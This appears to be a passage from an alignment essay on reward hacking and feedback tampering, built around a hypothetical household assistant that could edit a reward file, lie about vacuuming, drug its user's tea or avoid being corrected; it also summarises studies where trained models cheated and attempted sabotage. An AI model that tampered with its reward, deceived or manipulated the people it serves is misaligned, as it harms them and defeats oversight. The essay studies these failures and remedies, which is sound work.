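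Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple learner with such a trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't produce it. So training might increase a model's concern for people because thoughtful answers also tend to be correct, but only if the model had already learned some of that concern from text.

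*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* shows why with a simpler model. On each task, the model reasons about reward with probability *p* and otherwise relies on a local skill, such as a trick for sorting lists:

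expected reward = *p* × (reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − *p*) × (reward from the local skill).

Suppose engineers spread 1,000 rounds of training over 100 tasks. A skill specific to one task gets practice in only 10 rounds. A habit of seeking reward can benefit from all 1,000 if it carries over perfectly between tasks. The rarer this habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to overtake task-specific skills. The essay assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do. It describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic.

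A commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of working out what the person who set a task wants. That habit should benefit from varied training as much as reward-seeking does, provided that graders reward what people want. It does worse than reward-seeking when a grader rewards something else, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't work. If this inference is right, scoring errors weaken a bias toward people more than task variety does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that do about equally well in training.

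### Telling the model that the exploit is wanted

Since some scoring errors are unavoidable, engineers have tried to change what a model learns from them. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that an exploit is welcome, and leave that instruction out afterwards.

Suppose Ana's assistant earns high rewards in training by writing 9s into the file. It might learn that doing what people don't want is rewarded. Now suppose every training task comes with a note: "Please edit the file if you can, because we are testing the copying program." The actions and rewards are the same, but the assistant is now doing what somebody asked.

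In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

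This is good evidence that a model can learn different lessons from the same reward, depending on what accompanies it, but it doesn't prove that the model forms an explanation. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model later wrote in capitals but in English. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The same account could explain cheating without assuming that the model has a theory of what people want.

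The method may also leave the bad behaviour in place. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whose *Conditional misalignment* argues that common interventions can hide misalignment until certain cues appear in the context. Ana's assistant, for instance, might leave the file alone for months and then edit it when a repairman mentions the copying program.

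A sentence of context can affect what a model learns from a reward, which is encouraging for a theory-of-mind prior. But the sentence changes whether people want the exploit, not whether the reward comes from a person's feelings, a judgement or a file. A direct test would have to vary the source of the reward.

### A direct test

Part of the design comes from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), which trained two small language models under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own work, but the grade didn't affect training. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries under the third condition, its grades rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the outside measure. Models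 overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade didn't affect training, so only the inflation beyond that was due to the reward.

The following test is a suggestion that combines this design with the documents used by Højmark and colleagues. Researchers would make four copies of a model that had learned only from text, and train each on the same quantity of new documents:

| Copy | What its documents describe |
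|---|---|
| People | scores as reports of how somebody is doing |
| File | scores as entries that a program reads from a file |
| Kindness | people's needs, with no mention of scores |
| Plain | unrelated subjects, such as geology |

All four would then receive the same reward training in a simulated version of Ana's house. The simulation would separately record her comfort, her beliefs, the screen and the file. At this stage the assistant couldn't fool her or reach the equipment, so all the explanations would predict the same rewards.

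Next, the researchers would stop the training and unlock the other options: a lie that Ana would believe, a way to change the screen, and a way to write to the file. If the prior works, the People copy should clean under the bed and leave the equipment alone more often than either the Plain copy or the Kindness copy. If it does no better than the Kindness copy, the documents may have made the model nicer without affecting how it interprets a score. If the People copy left the file alone but lied as often as the others, it would have acquired a bias toward Ana's judgement rather than her experience.

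The last stage would resume training. In half of the runs, the reward would be the number in the file, edited or not. In the other half, it would come from a protected record of Ana's rating, so editing the file would not increase it. The researchers would count how many successful edits it took before a copy edited the file in half of its attempts. The earlier odds calculation suggests that a bias about what predicts the reward would disappear after a handful of successful edits. A copy that treated the file as evidence about Ana should need many more to reach the same rate of editing.

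Giving all four copies some automatically checked programming tasks would also show whether the People copy learns more slowly when the score doesn't come from a person. A smaller trial should involve real people, because a model may realise that a simulated Ana feels nothing. The model could advise volunteers on how to sleep better and receive their morning ratings as its reward, while wristbands recorded how they actually slept.

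## When the learner can change the person's experience

Suppose the bias works. Ana's assistant takes its reward to be about her mind, and it has no interest in the screen or the file. It could still go badly wrong:

1. The assistant aims at whatever it takes its reward to track.
2. It takes its reward to track something in Ana's mind.
3. It can change what is in Ana's mind directly, without doing anything useful for her.
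4. Doing so is sometimes easier than serving her well.

The assistant then has a reason to deceive, flatter or drug her.

TurnTrout would dispute the first premise, and the designers were hoping for the second. The third is hard to deny. Everitt and colleagues point out that some drugs raise pleasure directly, and that rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button that switched it on until they forgot to eat and sleep. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to collect more likes.

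The fourth premise depends on what the assistant can do and who is watching. A robot vacuum that can't reach the teapot may still be able to lie. David Silver has suggested that an AI which understood people's signals of happiness and distress would change course when it upset them. In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes answers that the AI could score even higher by forcing people to give happier signals, or by modifying them so that they do. Likewise, an AI told to improve somebody's fitness could raise their step count by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker.

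### Lies, pills and drugged tea

Under the judgement explanation, a lie is enough to earn the reward, but under the experience explanation the assistant has to change how Ana feels. It could do that by vacuuming, but also by slipping a mood-lifting drug into her evening tea, which would make her feel wonderful without reducing her sneezing.

| What the assistant does | Ana's judgement of its work | How she feels | Her view if she knew everything |
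|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums | good | good | approves |
| Skips the room and says it vacuumed | good | bad | objects |
| Skips the room and drugs her tea | good | good | objects |
| Brings the allergy pill she asked for | good | good | approves |

The pill and the drugged tea look the same in the middle two columns. Both change her feelings chemically, but neither explanation takes into account that she asked for the pill and doesn't know the tea is drugged.

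The experience explanation still gives her some protection, because drugging her is harder than lying to her. The assistant would have to obtain the drug, work out a dose and run up a pharmacy bill that her nephew might notice. But this protection shrinks as the assistant becomes more capable.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The assistant may not settle on the experience explanation, because the judgement explanation fits nearly the same data. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a similar problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

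At least two reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever the person is right. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on the video, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

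An assistant resembles the translator if it reads Ana's ratings as reports of how she is, and the simulator if it reads them as reports of what she believes. The parallel is loose, since the vault problem is about getting true answers and Ana's is about what the assistant aims for. But one result carries over. Christiano and colleagues note that if the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

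Suppose the designers start the assistant at odds of 1000 to 1 for experience over judgement. On some evenings the dust makes Ana sneeze, but she blames the pollen and gives an honest 9. If that 9 has a probability of 0.9 under the judgement explanation and 0.1 under the experience explanation, each such evening divides the odds by nine. After three such evenings the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and after four about 1 to 7, even though nobody has lied or touched the file. An assistant that expected Ana to make mistakes, as in Lang and Forré's model of mistaken beliefs, wouldn't lose confidence this way, because the two explanations would fit equally well and only the prior would favour one over the other.

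A general bias toward modeling minds could even help the unwanted simulator, because the simulator needs a good model of what a person would believe and the bias encourages the assistant to build one.

Researchers have looked for ways to get the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas among 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each:

- Reward a reporter whose answers change when the room changes but the picture doesn't. A simulator could pass by choosing at random among the rooms that a viewer would think possible.
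- Penalise a reporter whose workings would help somebody predict human beliefs. A simulator could pass if its workings were so scrambled that nobody could reuse them.
- Penalise sudden changes of answer. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's doesn't. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change inside the predictor and a large one in the world, so the translator's answers would jump too.

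The Alignment Research Center looks for any conceivable case in which a method fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would work in practice.

### Cutting the path through Ana

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something, other than to learn from it, only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. For feedback tampering in Ana's house, the path would be:

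assistant's action → Ana's state of mind → her rating → reward.

Their remedies remove the reason to use such a path. One is to have the agent judge every future by its current reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, this works only if the agent plans as if it would keep its present goal. It then has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. An agent that foresees how the user's correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks.

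Two other remedies, described earlier, are to treat the user's wishes as a hidden fact and to predict what feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a harmless policy. A fourth remedy bases the reward on what the agent believes rather than on what its sensors show. It is meant for cases like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

The drugged tea gets past all four if the assistant has the wrong goal, because there is a second path:

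assistant's action → Ana's mood → reward.

If the goal is that Ana feels good, this path is the task itself, and the remedies are designed to leave the task alone. Everitt and colleagues say that their designs don't settle how to specify a good reward function. The verdicts below apply their remedies to a case they don't discuss:

| Remedy | If the goal is that Ana feels good | If the goal is what Ana wants |
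|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present goal | drugs her | leaves the tea alone, since she would object now |
| Treat her wishes as a hidden fact | drugs her | leaves it alone, if it knows that the drug distorts her ratings |
| Predict her feedback under a harmless policy | drugs her, if that feedback would mention only her mood | leaves it alone, since she would have objected |
| Reward the assistant's beliefs | drugs her, since it rightly believes that she feels good | leaves it alone, if it also believes that she would object |

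Feelings pose another problem for the hidden-fact remedy, which requires feedback to have no side effects. Asking Ana how she feels can change how she feels, so an assistant that cared about her mood might avoid asking.

Armstrong and colleagues built a small experiment in which a robot avoids asking which career is right for it. The robot can go north to collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. Each step subtracts 0.1 from its score. It learns which career is right by asking a parent, and it already knows that both parents would say medicine. Until it asks, its learning process gives each career a weight of one half. Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope would score 0.7. Going straight for the money scores 4.9 by the robot's own learning process but −0.1 by what its parents would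 have said, so the robot takes the money and never asks.

Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process "riggable", the opposite of the "unriggable" kind described earlier. An assistant that learned this way might drug the tea and avoid asking Ana whether she minded.

Their solution is to make the process uninfluenceable, the stronger condition described earlier. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't change that reward. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will hold in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise the reward somebody would have written had they never switched the agent on, writing its own note no longer helps. A robot whose goal was fixed in a similar way fetched the stethoscope at once and scored 0.9.

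Ana's note would be the one she would have written about her tea if the assistant had stayed in its box. This handles the drug well. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. They also have to define "Ana" and "written" so that the machine can't satisfy the definitions in some unintended way.

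### Which Ana should decide

The envelope also fixes Ana's wishes at one moment, and people change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose standards should apply when an AI can change them. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before any exposure, Bob rates the first one at −100. After it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at 100.

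If the system counts each rating as Bob gives it, three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps its best plan is to convert him. Drugged tea could have the same figures if Ana hates the first dose while sober but loves the rest once she is drugged.

Judging everything by Ana's initial standards would protect her if she were sober when the assistant arrived, but if she were already dependent on the drug, it would keep her dependent. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of at the start, and then encourages unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned.

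We can't tell from the numbers alone which standards are right. Suppose the −100 is Ana's dread of a course of allergy injections, and the later 100s are her delight at being able to breathe. Most people would side with the later Ana, although the figures are the same as for the tea. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose standards count. Each rule either leads to influence that people wouldn't want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only action it allows. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

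Another approach is to limit what the assistant can learn from a changed Ana. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. He also suggests that human compassion relies on a detector that learns only when other people are physically present, so time away from them doesn't weaken it. By analogy, the assistant could learn what comfort looks like only from days when an engineer had checked that nobody was interfering with Ana. One successful dose would then not teach it that drugging her is rewarding.

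This guards against an assistant forming a habit by accident, but it doesn't stop an assistant that already aims at good feelings and thinks of the drug while planning.

### What Ana values besides how she feels

The drugged tea would be less troubling if good feelings were all that mattered to Ana. Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, tests this idea by imagining a machine that can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank and believe they are real. If you would refuse to plug in for life, you seem to value something besides experience.

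In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a futurist telling him that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery without the work. He replied that he would make sure never to take them. He thinks full value requires both a discovery and someone to enjoy it. He also cares whether people reached their state by their own efforts or somebody arranged it for them, even if they would never find out.

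One defender of happiness, commenting on the essay, argues that if Yudkowsky values real discovery, it must be because valuing it makes him happy. That comes close to making the claim true by definition, since the same could be said of any value. A better reply is that people may refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have. If you learned that you had been in the machine since birth, you might not want to leave, and then your refusal to enter would be weaker evidence for the value of reality. Even so, Ana would object to the tea, and an assistant that is supposed to serve her should have a strong reason before overruling her.

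The assistant could perhaps aim at something deeper than momentary pleasure. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), considers the human reward function, a person's innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food and some kinds of company are rewarding, injury is not, and making progress in learning seems to be rewarding too. A life high in this kind of reward might therefore include friendship, knowledge and achievement, which is a reason to aim for it.

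One objection is that reward may be a signal inside the brain, in which case direct stimulation could produce a high-reward life. This repeats the original problem inside Ana's head, because her brain has its own reward channel. Butlin suggests being wary of any target on which a life in something like Nozick's experience machine would score highly. Another objection is that people may have several reward functions, or none.

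The experience explanation can be read narrowly or broadly. "How things are for Ana" can mean just how she feels, or it can also include her health, whether people are honest with her and whether she runs her own life. The broad reading rules out the tea. But whether somebody is lying to Ana is not a state of her mind, so a bias toward mental states wouldn't lead the assistant to the broad reading.

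### Protecting her ability to choose

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that a safe AI should increase people's power to affect their own future, because that power is useful for almost any goal. The AI would then need no detailed account of what people value. The usual measure of this power is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry into the future state of the world. In a fully predictable world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person could bring about. If Ana could bring about any of eight outcomes this evening, she has three bits of empowerment. If the assistant sedates her until morning, only one outcome is possible and she has zero bits.

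The measure rules out a sedative, but possibly not the mood-lifting drug. It counts what Ana could do, not what she would want to do, so a drug that only removed her wish to act would still leave her with three bits. Cannell accepts that a practical version should count only outcomes a person could realistically reach.

Researchers have begun to test the idea. In an experiment Cannell describes, an assistant opened doors for another agent without knowing its goal. But when the assistant could plan only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel with few exits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports successful assistance in the cooking game Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program, leaving the design decisions to the programmer.

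A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that such an AI would want people to pile up resources and never spend them. The commenter also asks how the measure would distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for somebody from one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be better at getting it. Cannell replies that a very capable AI would find it easier to earn the money itself, and that learned human values could cover short-term pleasures. The first reply is about effort and doesn't give the AI a reason to leave minds alone. Cannell also expects the AI to use "clever words" to steer people toward greater power, and perhaps eventually to change their minds more directly, though he argues that such changes would probably be in their long-term interest. Ana's assistant might therefore not drug her tea but still talk her out of her holidays.

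### The dinner party

So far, Ana has rated work done for her. Now suppose she asks the assistant to cook for six guests. Five enjoy the fish stew, but the sixth feels ill and is too polite to mention it. Ana has a lovely evening and gives the dinner a 9.

That 9 fits both the hypothesis that the reward tracks Ana's pleasure and the hypothesis that it tracks what she believes about her guests. It may also fit the hypothesis that the reward tracks the guests' own experiences, depending on how the assistant combines them. If the stew was worth 2 to each of the five and −8 to the sixth, the dinner was a modest success judged by the total of 2, but a failure judged by the guest who fared worst. A theory-of-mind prior favours explanations that involve somebody's mind, without specifying whose.

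*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the usual empowerment measure for a similar gap, because it doesn't specify how to combine several people's power. Cannell thinks the answer depends on how broadly the AI recognises agents, and accepts that these might include animals, the dead and even fictional characters. Recognising agents that broadly brings back the danger that the AI will serve minds that don't exist.

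Ana's later behaviour could help show what her rating was about. If the sixth guest phones the next morning and she then wants to change her 9 to a 3, even though she enjoyed the evening herself, she meant the rating to be about her guests. An assistant that treats her ratings as evidence of what she wants should treat that call as useful information, whereas one that optimizes only her mood has an incentive to prevent it.

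But the assistant can't leave the whole question to Ana. She might seat a cousin she dislikes beside a draughty window and enjoy watching him shiver. Her rating and her happiness would both go up. The assistant can't learn from her ratings that the cousin counts too, so somebody has to decide that.
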